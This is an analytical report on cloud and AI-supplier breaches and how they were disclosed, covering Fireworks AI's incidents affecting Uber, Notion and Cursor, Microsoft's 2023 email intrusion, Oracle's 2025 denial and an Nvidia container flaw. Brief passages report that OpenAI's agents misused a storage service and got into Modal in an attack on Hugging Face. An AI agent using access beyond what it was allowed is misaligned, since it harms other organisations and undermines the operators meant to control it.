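| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the intruders reached | Notion |
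| 9 November | Notion writes to affected customers; Fireworks publishes a fuller account | Notion's customers, the public |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general | State authorities |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes an account that traces its incident to Fireworks | The public |

Notion has not stated which breach exposed its data, so the next table counts its delay from both.

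| From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks finds the misuse, 6 October | Intruder reaches Uber's data, 7 October | 1 day |
| Fireworks finds the misuse, 6 October | Fireworks tells Uber, 9 October | 3 days |
| Intruder reaches Uber's data, 7 October | Fireworks tells Uber, 9 October | 2 days |
| Fireworks tells Uber, 9 October | Uber files state notices, 10 November | 32 days |
| Attackers breach the cloud provider, 23 October | Intruder reaches Fireworks, 24 October | 1 day |
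| Fireworks finds the misuse, 6 October | Fireworks first tells Notion, 2 November | 27 days |
| Intruder reaches Fireworks' machines, 24 October | Fireworks first tells Notion, 2 November | 9 days |
| Fireworks first tells Notion, 2 November | Fireworks warns that customer data may be involved, 6 November | 4 days |
| Fireworks confirms the affected data, 8 November | Notion writes to customers, 9 November | 1 day |
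| Intruder reaches Fireworks' machines, 24 October | Fireworks describes the hosting breach in public, 9 November | 16 days |

The credentials still gave access to Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks found the misuse. Uber cut the connection on the day it heard, and could have done so on the 6th if Fireworks had called then. But Fireworks may not have known by then that the intruder could reach Uber's storage. Its first bulletin described a different target, the secrets that customers had stored with Fireworks for evaluation jobs.

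The intruder reached Fireworks a day after the incident at the cloud provider. The published accounts don't say when the provider warned Fireworks, and Fireworks may have discovered the intruder itself. Until one of the two companies publishes the date of the warning, outsiders can't tell how much of the nine-day delay before Notion heard anything was due to Fireworks.

Uber took much longer to file its notices than Fireworks had taken to warn Uber. *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the filings in three states cover 7,870 people: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Uber also notified people in California and Illinois but gave no count. Uber says it has found no misuse so far (Bureau of AI, *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*, 2026). Working out whose details were in the stolen files takes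 time. Still, Uber protected its own systems within hours of hearing from Fireworks, while its drivers waited another month for the notices they needed to protect themselves.

### Which breach reached which customer

Uber's data was stolen in the credential breach. The dates rule out the hosting breach, which happened more than two weeks after the intruder had reached the data and Fireworks had reported it. In its notice, Uber also attributes the theft to the provider's stolen internal credentials.

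David adds, citing Uber's notice, that the intruder read a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off. Bureau of AI describes the target as Uber's account with Fireworks. David covers the filing in more detail, so his version is probably right. The difference affects who could have investigated. Uber would normally have the access logs for an environment it built, and could search them without asking Fireworks. But those logs would show Fireworks' valid credentials opening storage that Fireworks was supposed to open, and on 7 October only Fireworks knew that somebody else was using those credentials.

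Notion's chats were probably exposed in the hosting breach, but the companies' statements don't establish this. Notion's advisory refers only to "the recent Fireworks AI Incident". Fireworks first contacted Notion nine days after the hosting breach, which suggests that breach was the source. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, also cites an unnamed person who said the hosting breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. But Bloomberg and David both report that the investigation of the credential breach found stolen datasets too. Those datasets could have included Notion's chats, and Fireworks may have notified Notion late because the investigation was slow.

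Cursor's case is even harder to tie to one breach. Cursor wrote that Fireworks had exposed a key Cursor had issued to it, but gave no date for the exposure. The intruder then needed time to search the stolen records and work through several of Cursor's systems before 29 October. The later breach left five days for this, which would probably be enough for attackers with automated tools, and the earlier one left 23 days, which certainly would be. The timing therefore fits either breach.

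David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' incidents. It also isn't clear whether the same people carried out both breaches. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models. Google's security researchers had warned of this practice, called LLMjacking, a week earlier. Bloomberg understood Fireworks to be blaming the group only for the credential breach, and reported that the company had given no information about who was behind the other. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) applies Fireworks' attribution to both breaches and adds that it could not check the claim.

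Reports still had not named the cloud provider by mid-November, and Stan, writing on 15 November, could describe it only as a cloud provider. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and they had added three more by 3 November. They do not connect any of these with the hosting breach, and with so many incidents disclosed that month, a matching date would be weak evidence of a link.

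The provider may have warned its other tenants privately, but those tenants' customers don't know the provider's name, so they can't ask whether their suppliers use it. OpenAI's agents had misused a storage service, "Organization 1", in July, and OpenAI left that service's customers in much the same position.

### From a shared key to a tampered extension

Cursor's software includes an AI agent that writes and edits code, and Cursor keeps records of what the agent did in some users' sessions. It stored a set of these records, mostly from 2025, and issued Fireworks a key that let it read them. Cursor had permission to train models on the records, which came only from users who had not turned on its Privacy Mode.

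An intruder obtained the key and copied records. The key was read-only, so the intruder could not use it to alter or delete anything. But a few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with these, the intruder got into some of Cursor's online business tools and reached archived source code, customer support emails, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff.

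Another stolen credential let the intruder write to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where programmers get add-ons for their editor. On 29 October the intruder replaced cached copies of one extension, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with versions that tried to open a backdoor, or hidden way into the user's computer. Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day says the exposure lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected copies. The backdoor would not have worked fully on most of their machines because it needed administrator rights that the extension did not have.

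In Cursor's account, the intruder used a valid credential at each of these steps, and no step involved a software flaw. Vulnerability disclosure could not have helped, because there was nothing to patch or assign a CVE. The useful warning would have been an incident notice from Fireworks that said to replace every key ever given to the company.

Cursor does not mention receiving any such notice. It says its own monitoring found the unauthorised activity, and that it only then deactivated Fireworks' key. Fireworks may also have warned Cursor, since a spokesperson told Bloomberg in November that the company was working with Notion, Cursor and others.

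Cursor was much more thorough with its own users. Its notice included the digital fingerprints of the tampered files, the attacker's network address and scripts for cleaning up affected computers. It emailed administrators a list of the keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued the exposed credentials to revoke them, which protects people who never open the email. It got the company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline, so installed copies of the tampered files could no longer connect to it.

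### When Anthropic learned

Fireworks exposed one of Cursor's keys, and the intruder used the access it gave to tamper with Anthropic's product in Cursor's marketplace. Fireworks had no obvious reason to consider Anthropic. Anthropic has a large contract with Cursor's owner, SpaceX, but it is for computing capacity, and there is no public sign that it provides for notice about products in Cursor's marketplace.

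Neither Anthropic nor Cursor has published when Anthropic found out or who told it. Anthropic very probably knew by 30 October, when Hall (2026) reported in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, an advisory from the security firm Phorion, that the affected version number had also disappeared from two other places that distribute Claude Code. Hall credits Cursor with the removals, but Cursor does not control Anthropic's listings there, so Anthropic or the operators of those services most likely withdrew the version. Anthropic's awareness was public by 4 November. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) relays a post, which The Register had quoted, in which a member of Anthropic's technical staff said that the company's official channels were unaffected.

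In between, people suspected Anthropic. Hall's headline called the incident a compromise of the official extension. About 13 hours after Cursor had removed the copies, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that the malicious version was on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. It also named the Anthropic employee who owned the listing. OpenSourceMalware acknowledged that it did not know how the compromise had happened.

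Cursor's notice had already stated that Anthropic did not make the malicious version. Cursor did not explain until 13 November that the intruder had written directly to Cursor's cache and that Open VSX never held the malware. This contradicts OpenSourceMalware, which believed it had analysed a copy from Open VSX. Cursor's account is more credible, partly because it places the fault in Cursor's own systems.

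For those two weeks, people outside Cursor had little evidence of whether Anthropic had been careless. With a copy of the tampered file, Anthropic could have settled the main question quickly by comparing it with the published release and checking its own publishing records. Without the file, it would have had to treat an employee's account as possibly stolen. A company whose name is on a tampered product therefore needs the file itself within hours. The file is easy to send and reveals nothing about the sender's customers.

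### How Fireworks' account widened

In its first bulletin, in early October, Fireworks reported that an intruder had used internal credentials to access secrets, such as keys and tokens, in a limited number of customer accounts. According to David's summary, Fireworks had no evidence at that point that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

On 9 November, after an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks reported that the intrusion was much worse than it had first indicated. It said the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Its early reassurance had covered both models and datasets. Fireworks also disclosed the hosting breach, but still did not explain how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

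Bot Mutiny reports that Fireworks found no effect on its inference and training products, and that Fireworks does not store payment card numbers. The statement about inference could easily have misled customers, because the intruders took transcripts of chats between Notion's customers and Notion's AI assistant. Notion had used Fireworks partly to classify these chats, for a feature that shows companies how they use AI. Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain any data, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as later finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used".

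Both companies' statements can be true if Fireworks' live service was untouched and the intruders found the retained copies elsewhere, perhaps on the development machines. But a customer with a no-retention promise in its contract would have thought its chats were safe when it read that inference was unaffected. After a breach, any customer of an inference provider should ask where copies of its data exist, including copies that the contract forbids.

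Fireworks' first notice to Notion, on the evening of 2 November, had a similar problem. It described a small set of data that turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning anyway. On 6 November Fireworks reported that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which data. Notion said the breach affected less than 1% of its workspaces and that most of the chats had no label linking them to a person or company. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on 17 November that Notion had since also found exposed keys to other companies' services.

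Fireworks had a commercial reason to play the breaches down. Bloomberg reported that it was discussing new investment at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, about twice its July valuation. There is no evidence that this incentive affected its notices. Such investigations normally find more as they go on, so a company that publishes early will usually have to correct itself. Fireworks published its corrections and told law enforcement and the affected customers.

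### Mixpanel, a year earlier

OpenAI had been in Notion's position in November 2025. It had been using a company called Mixpanel to measure how people used the site where developers manage their accounts. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, on a date OpenAI does not give, and handed over the affected data on 25 November. The next day, OpenAI published its notice and was contacting users.

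The supplier took 16 days to do its part, and OpenAI took one. Notion also wrote to its customers a day after Fireworks had confirmed the affected dataset. These are only two cases, but in both the customer could act almost immediately once it had the data, and could do little for its own users before then. A contract that requires notice within three days but doesn't cover handing over the data would not have changed either date.

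OpenAI's notice needed correcting too, because it first described the people affected as users of its API, the service that developers use to connect their software to OpenAI's models. On 19 December, 23 days later, OpenAI added that some ChatGPT users were also affected, namely those who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified all of them in the original round, so only the public description had been wrong.

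The stolen data consisted of names, email addresses, rough locations and similar details. A criminal could use it to write a convincing fake email but not to log in, and OpenAI did not advise anyone to change passwords or keys. Sixteen days was a long time for users to go without a warning about fake emails, but the delay would have been far more dangerous if the data had included live keys.

### Early partial notice or late complete notice

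The added danger can be estimated from two company keys that Read and McCarthy traced to one of October's platform breaches. They did not say which breach. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested each key with a single request to an AI model, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

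Heavy use of one of the keys began four days after the first test. The thieves made about 800,000 requests to models on Amazon's Bedrock service in thirty hours, most of them to Anthropic's Claude Opus models, before the key stopped working for them. About 90% of the requests succeeded.

No supplier could realistically have warned the owner within 30 minutes. A warning after three days, the time Fireworks took to reach Uber, would have arrived before the heavy use began, but one after nine days, the shorter estimate for Notion, would have arrived after it ended. This is only one key, and other thieves may be faster. Still, the case suggests that a warning in the first few days after a theft helps the key's owner a great deal, even if the supplier still knows almost nothing about what else the intruder took.

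Acting early on limited information can disrupt service. Notion switched off a feature, and Cursor acknowledged that it had disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required", which interrupted its customers' work. Both companies could reverse these steps, but they could not have reversed a theft of data.

On 4 November, Notion also deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems, a step it could not easily reverse. Two days later it heard that customers' chats might be involved, and it then depended on the dataset that Fireworks supplied on 8 November to find out what had leaked. Fireworks or its investigators had evidently kept copies, so the deletion may have done no harm. But a customer that receives a partial notice would do better to cut the connection and replace its keys first, and to delete its data only once it has a copy.

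The better objection to early notice is that people believe its reassurances. Fireworks' first bulletin gave Notion little reason to disconnect in October, because it reported no evidence of access to datasets or inference traffic. Cursor's first notice named one tampered version of the extension and reported no evidence that others were affected. By 4 November the notice listed two versions. A programmer who had the second version and checked it against the original notice could reasonably have kept working with the backdoor installed.

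In each of these cases, the early warning was right about the danger but wrong about how far it extended. This is more a reason to write early notices differently than to send them later. "We have no evidence of access to datasets" can mean that investigators searched complete logs and found nothing, or that nobody has looked yet, and readers will usually assume the first. A supplier could list which systems it has and hasn't examined, and tell customers to treat the unexamined ones as exposed.

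Another problem with waiting for a complete account is that it may never arrive. Notion's list was still growing 15 days after its first notice, and Fireworks had not finished investigating when it published in November.

Early warnings are less useful to individuals. An Uber driver who heard on 9 October that some drivers' details might have leaked could have watched for fraud, but had no key to replace or connection to cut, and most drivers who got such a message would have worried needlessly. It makes sense for a company to wait to notify individuals until it knows whose data is involved, provided that it doesn't then take a month to tell them. A supplier should tell the companies that have given it keys or data on the day it finds the misuse, and share whatever it knows by then.

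## Breaches at Microsoft in 2023 and Oracle in 2025

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group read senior US officials' email on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft learned of it from a customer. In early 2025, a hacker stole login records from old Oracle servers, and Oracle publicly denied that anyone had breached its cloud. In both cases, the provider held most of the evidence, so its customers depended on it to find out what had happened.

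Neither breach is known to have involved an AI lab, but labs now rent a great deal of computing capacity from these companies. Anthropic has committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Much more is known about the Microsoft case because the US government had a body to investigate it, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that began work in 2022. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) draws on evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims.

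### The customer that noticed

The intruders had one of the signing keys that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. With it they could forge proof of a login and open a mailbox without a password. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let the key also open the accounts of companies and government agencies, so the intruders could read essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

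Microsoft's systems accepted the forged logins as real. On 15 June 2023, security staff at the State Department noticed something odd in their mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, to detect programs that didn't normally open mailboxes. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff looked into it and contacted Microsoft the same day.

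The State Department could read that log because it had paid for the premium government licence required to access it. Few if any of the other victims had bought one. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, later re-created most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Any customer with the log therefore had a chance of detecting them.

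The log offered only a chance of detection, though. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's staff had spent three years dealing with odd access to mailboxes before their rule caught anything this serious.

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected a device. It realised only on 26 June that they were forging logins with its own key. (The Board's chronology lists Microsoft disabling the key two days earlier, with no explanation for the order.) Microsoft counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The intruders read the mail of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

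### Customers without the log

Microsoft contacted the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. Microsoft initially said the intruders had first gained access on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Commerce asked for the logs to check for itself. Microsoft had not collected the premium log for customers without the licence, so when it switched that logging on for Commerce, the log covered only later activity. Microsoft also handed over parts of some other records and a list of network addresses to search for, but Commerce still could not establish everything the intruders had done.

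Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty, since the British victims did not have the premium logs either. It also spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' phones and other devices as it could, because Microsoft's early advice had led it to suspect, wrongly, that the intruders were stealing login tokens from them.

Microsoft's warning that somebody was reading the mailboxes was correct and immediately useful, but its explanation of how they got in was only a theory, and recipients acted on it as though it were established. This drawback of early notice was less clear in the Fireworks breaches. The Board recommended that providers tell customers what they don't know as well as what they do.

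Some of the best evidence came from a company outside the dispute, a US hosting firm that had rented a server to the intruders. The government served legal papers on the firm and on 21 June obtained a copy of the server's disk, which led the State Department to another compromised account. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face, as a private company, could only have asked Modal for its records.

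Microsoft also had trouble reaching individual victims, some of whom mistook its text messages, emails and pop-up alerts for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. He learned of the intrusion when the FBI contacted him a month later. Where the intruders had opened officials' personal accounts, the law initially stopped Microsoft from giving the officials' names to their employers, and Microsoft suggested that the government get a warrant. Microsoft also named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first public post, on 11 July, without warning the department first, although no such legal obstacle prevented a warning.

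Microsoft was also slow to talk to CISA, because it wanted to be more certain of the cause before sharing data. CISA eventually contacted Microsoft, which confirmed that it had already watched CISA re-create the attack in a test account. This suggests how much more the provider could see than anyone else. Microsoft then gave CISA detailed briefings. The FBI told the Board that Microsoft's help had been critical to understanding the attack.

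### How the key was stolen

In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave customers an explanation of how the intruders got the key. Microsoft said a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, containing the key. Staff had moved the snapshot to the ordinary corporate network, where the intruders later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route but acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could prove the theft. It also wrote that its technical investigation "has concluded".

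Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the public post. When the Board kept asking about the post, Microsoft replied once that the errors were "not material", and another time that explaining how it was deciding whether to update the post would reveal privileged legal advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

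The Board was right to call the error important, because the September post had described a series of faults and marked each as corrected. If the key left by some other route, those repairs may not have closed it, and a customer deciding whether to trust Azure with something valuable would want to know that. Microsoft's defence is that the correction didn't change who had been affected or what customers needed to do. It still believed that operational mistakes had let the key out of the secure system and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account.

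Microsoft dated the correction and left the original text below it, but for at least four months before correcting it, the company had let customers keep relying on an account it knew was wrong.

### What Microsoft changed

The Board made 25 recommendations. The table lists those most relevant to logging and disclosure alongside the steps Microsoft later took. The descriptions of those steps come from Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* and *Securing our future* (2025), and from a Microsoft executive quoted by the trade publication TechTarget.

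| The Board's recommendation | Microsoft's step |
| --- | --- |
| Stop selling security logs as an extra | Gives standard customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types |
| Log all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own, and keep the logs for six months | Keeps standard customers' logs for 180 days, up from 90 |
| Keep logs of access to signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires | Keeps its login systems' security logs for two years |
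| Say what is known and not known, and correct errors promptly | Has new procedures for telling customers about incidents |

Microsoft announced the wider logging on 19 July 2023, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion. CISA's director said that the agency and Microsoft had been working on it for over a year, so CISA had been pressing for these logs well before the State Department needed them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) reports that Microsoft did not announce a public preview of the new records until May 2024, and that customers who had customised their mailbox settings had to switch on some of the records by hand. Directions on Microsoft (2023) noted that premium customers would still get more logging. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* explains how to use the new logs,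 which may help some of the organisations that had never looked at them.

Two years of logs is slightly less than the Board asked for. The difference is small if Microsoft replaces its keys about once a month, but the stolen key was seven years old, and two years of logs would not have covered most of its life. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It has since automated the process and moved the keys into dedicated hardware, so two years of logs is probably adequate as long as the automation keeps running.

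In his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2024), accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. He promised to act on the 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft and said that part of senior executives' pay would depend on security. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who had sat on the Board, credited the company with significant effort. Microsoft reported in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that it had fully met three of its security objectives, nearly met three more and made significant progress on twelve. Customers have to trust Microsoft on most of this. The Board had wanted CISA to check the big providers' practices every year and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer.

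The new logs cover email and office software, but a lab that rents Azure to train models would worry more about its weights. It would want a log like MailItemsAccessed for the storage that holds them, with an entry for every read, including reads by Microsoft's own staff and programs. The Board found that neither Microsoft nor other providers had such logs for every type of critical data. Without them, a thief with a forged login could copy the weights, and the lab would have no record of it.

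### What Oracle called its cloud

21CTO's *Oracle Cloud Breach* reports that a hacker posted stolen Oracle data on a criminal forum on 20 March 2025 and claimed to have records of more than 140,000 Oracle Cloud users. Oracle first responded that the credentials were not for Oracle Cloud and that no customers had lost data, according to Daily Security Review's *Oracle Cloud Breach Confirmed, Data Theft Impacts Legacy Systems*. About 18 days after the post, Oracle emailed customers to say that a hacker had got into two old servers.

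Oracle's side of the table below comes mainly from that email, quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle says "obsolete servers" hacked, denies cloud breach*, and from calls to clients, described in Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach*. The other side comes from Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers, denies breach of cloud* and from SecurityWeek, which relayed findings by the security company CybelAngel and the researcher Kevin Beaumont. OCI is Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the company's current cloud.

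| | Oracle | Customers and researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the hacker got in | Two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI | Probably Oracle Cloud Classic, an older service that Oracle had renamed |
| Age of the data | Last used in 2017 | Some from late 2024; the hacker later posted records dated 2025 |
| What was taken | User names, and passwords in a form nobody could use | Names, email addresses and other login records; several customers confirmed samples as genuine |
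| Customers' own systems | Hacker did not reach them | No confirmed case |
| How customers heard | Calls to some clients, then the email | At first only by word of mouth, with nothing in writing |
| When Oracle knew | Not stated in the email's published extracts | Late February, with a ransom demand in early March |

Oracle may have been right about the point that mattered most to it. Login records with scrambled passwords are much less dangerous than a way into customers' systems, and nobody has shown that the hacker found one. The customers who checked the samples confirmed only that the names and addresses were theirs. The newest data came from the hacker, who was trying to sell it and so had reason to make it look recent. Computing, which was otherwise very critical, accepted that Oracle's statement was "technically true".

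But the first denial depended on what "Oracle Cloud" meant. According to Beaumont, Oracle had renamed its older service Oracle Classic, so a breach there did not count as a breach of Oracle Cloud. A company that had signed up for Oracle's cloud years earlier could hardly be expected to know which service its accounts were on. It would have concluded from the denial that it was safe and left its passwords unchanged. Customers who had moved from the old service to the new one and kept the same passwords had the same reason not to change them.

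The definition also affected whom Oracle called. If Oracle counted only customers of the old servers as affected, it had no reason to contact anyone else, and those customers' own customers had only the public denial to rely on. Phone calls are also hard to act on, because a security team can't search its logs for something a colleague half remembers, and it can't forward the conversation to its own customers. Tech Monitor reported that this was the second breach Oracle had disclosed to clients within a month, so some clients may not have been sure which breach they were hearing about.

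Modal's 2026 claim that its platform had not been breached was also narrow, but Modal explained at the same time how OpenAI's agents had got in. In March 2025, Oracle could have protected its reputation in much the same way by saying that OCI was unaffected and that the records appeared to come from an older login system whose users should change their passwords. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's handling of the episode as an example of what companies can do when no policy requires them to be open.

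A lab may depend on systems it has never heard of. For example, a hyperscaler's newest GPU cluster can share a login service with ten-year-old products. A lab would benefit from a contract that defines "the cloud" as every provider system that could expose its accounts and data, whatever the provider calls the product.

### Three AI services fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all failed within about 90 minutes, and people suspected a shared cloud provider. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the cause as "possibly linked to Microsoft Azure", but it wrongly dates the outage to June 2024.

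There is no good evidence for the Azure theory. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages* reports that Azure, Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare had announced no major incident at the time, and that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports, from the companies' incident records, that ChatGPT was the last of the three to go down, at 10:43 a.m. Eastern time, and that all three were back by 1:07 p.m. Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes. An OpenAI spokesperson blamed "a routing error". Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google's status history showed no such incident.

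Notebookcheck (2026) did about as much as an outsider could, using the status pages of OpenAI, Claude and Azure and another news report. Azure's page showed no incident, which counts against the theory, but Microsoft writes that page. A fault at SpaceX might be a better explanation, since Anthropic rents data centres from SpaceX, which also runs Grok. But that would not obviously explain the ChatGPT outage, and there is no public evidence for it either. Three separate faults on one morning would be an unlikely coincidence, but these services fail so often that some of their outages will eventually overlap.

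Customers had no more information than the press. Duke University's IT department told students and staff in its log, *AI* (2026), that OpenAI's services were down everywhere, with no estimate for their return. At 11:29 a.m., when Claude had been failing for at least 46 minutes, the department added that Claude was also having problems and referred readers to its status page. If an attack on a shared provider had caused the outages, Duke's log would probably have looked the same for the first few hours, and a university that kept keys or data with that provider would have had no reason to start replacing them.

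### Reviving the review board

The Board no longer exists, so it cannot settle questions like these. On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Board's, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into nine US telecoms companies. Former members told Axios that it had taken years to work out how to run an investigation and that any successors would probably have to start again (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). In February 2025 the department's deputy secretary said it would bring the Board back "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2026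 the Atlantic Council was still asking Congress to re-establish it.

An acting secretary could dismiss all the Board's members with a memo because an executive order, rather than a law, had created it. The Department of Homeland Security had drafted a bill to establish the Board in law (DHS, 2023), and a new board would need a similar law to outlast a change of president.

The first Board also had faults that a law alone would not fix. Government Executive (2025) reported a Republican lawmaker's complaint that nobody could tell how the department chose members, and that people from industry could end up investigating their competitors. Four of the twelve members who took part in the Microsoft review came from outside government. One, the deputy chair Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software and gave evidence to the review. Another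 worked for Verizon, and the Board's next subject was telecoms companies. There is no sign that either man's background distorted the Microsoft findings, most of which rest on what Microsoft itself told the Board, but a company that dislikes a finding is likely to bring up such ties.

Alperovitch called the Board unsustainable in its old form and wants an independent body whose members work for it full time. That would resolve most of the conflicts of interest, but the members would have less current knowledge of the industry. This loss would be greater for AI, because most of the people who understand how labs run their largest clusters work for a lab or a cloud company.

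He also wants the Board to have the power to compel evidence. Microsoft answered the Board's questions voluntarily, but he said some telecoms companies refused to share details of the Salt Typhoon break-ins because the Board was part of CISA. Without subpoenas, a board can investigate only companies that choose to cooperate, and companies with the most to hide may refuse. The Atlantic Council also supports subpoena power and adds that the first Board had too few staff.

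One objection to subpoenas is that companies would answer them through their lawyers and volunteer nothing. Microsoft invoked legal privilege even in a voluntary review, and a subpoena would not normally override that. But customers in these cases mostly lacked ordinary factual material, such as dates, logs and the names of the systems involved, and subpoenas work reasonably well for obtaining it. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) argued for keeping and improving the board's original structure, which its creators loosely modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

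A board like this would not have helped anyone replace a key in time, since the Microsoft review took seven months from its announcement to its report. But the review did get Microsoft to make a public correction it had put off for months, and it gave customers a detailed record of the incident that they could not have assembled themselves. The researchers OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack could examine only the period and the questions that OpenAI had agreed to. A board with legal powers could have asked about the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents, and could ask the unnamed cloud company behind Fireworks' second breach when it warned its tenants.

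The board could examine those cases only if Congress defined its remit to include them. The Atlantic Council wants clearer criteria for which incidents qualify, and suggests that any separate AI board should also cover cloud security. Otherwise, an AI board might investigate the lab while a cyber board investigates the cloud company, each with only some of the records.

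## Software flaws that many cloud providers share

Cloud companies run many of the same programs, so one software flaw can expose customers of many clouds on the same day, whereas the breaches at Microsoft, Oracle and Fireworks each exposed customers of a single company. The person who finds such a flaw often works for none of the affected cloud companies.

In 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found such a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, and the Toolkit connects a container to the server's GPUs. To do this, part of the Toolkit runs outside the container with full administrator rights on the server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this part accepted some settings from the container it was connecting. A customer could therefore take over the server by building a container whose settings made the Toolkit run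 the customer's code.

Wiz said that managed AI services at all the major clouds used the Toolkit, so a customer could not count on avoiding the flaw by switching provider. The risk was highest where many customers ran their own containers on the same servers, because one customer could have read or altered the others' data and models. Wiz sells software that finds vulnerable machines, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Nvidia also rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10.

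Wiz demonstrated the attack at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and earned $30,000 for it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Wiz says it reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025, but the contest organiser's advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2025), gives the date as 5 June. The first date may be the handover at the contest and the second the formal report. Nvidia published its bulletin and a CVE on 15 July, so it had either 59 or 40 days to prepare.

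Neither timeline mentions a cloud company being told about the flaw in advance. Nvidia may have warned members of its early notice programme, but cloud companies outside it would have learned of the flaw from the bulletin. They then had two days to update their servers before Wiz published its explanation with a short example of the attack. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry that CISA added on 18 July lists no known use of the flaw by attackers.

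### From private report to public notice

Wiz and Nvidia followed the usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the software's maker. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most cloud servers. *Security bugs*, part of the kernel's documentation, for example, requires reports to include the affected versions, a description of the problem and a "reproducer", a program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. Without a reproducer, the kernel's developers can't tell whether a repair works.

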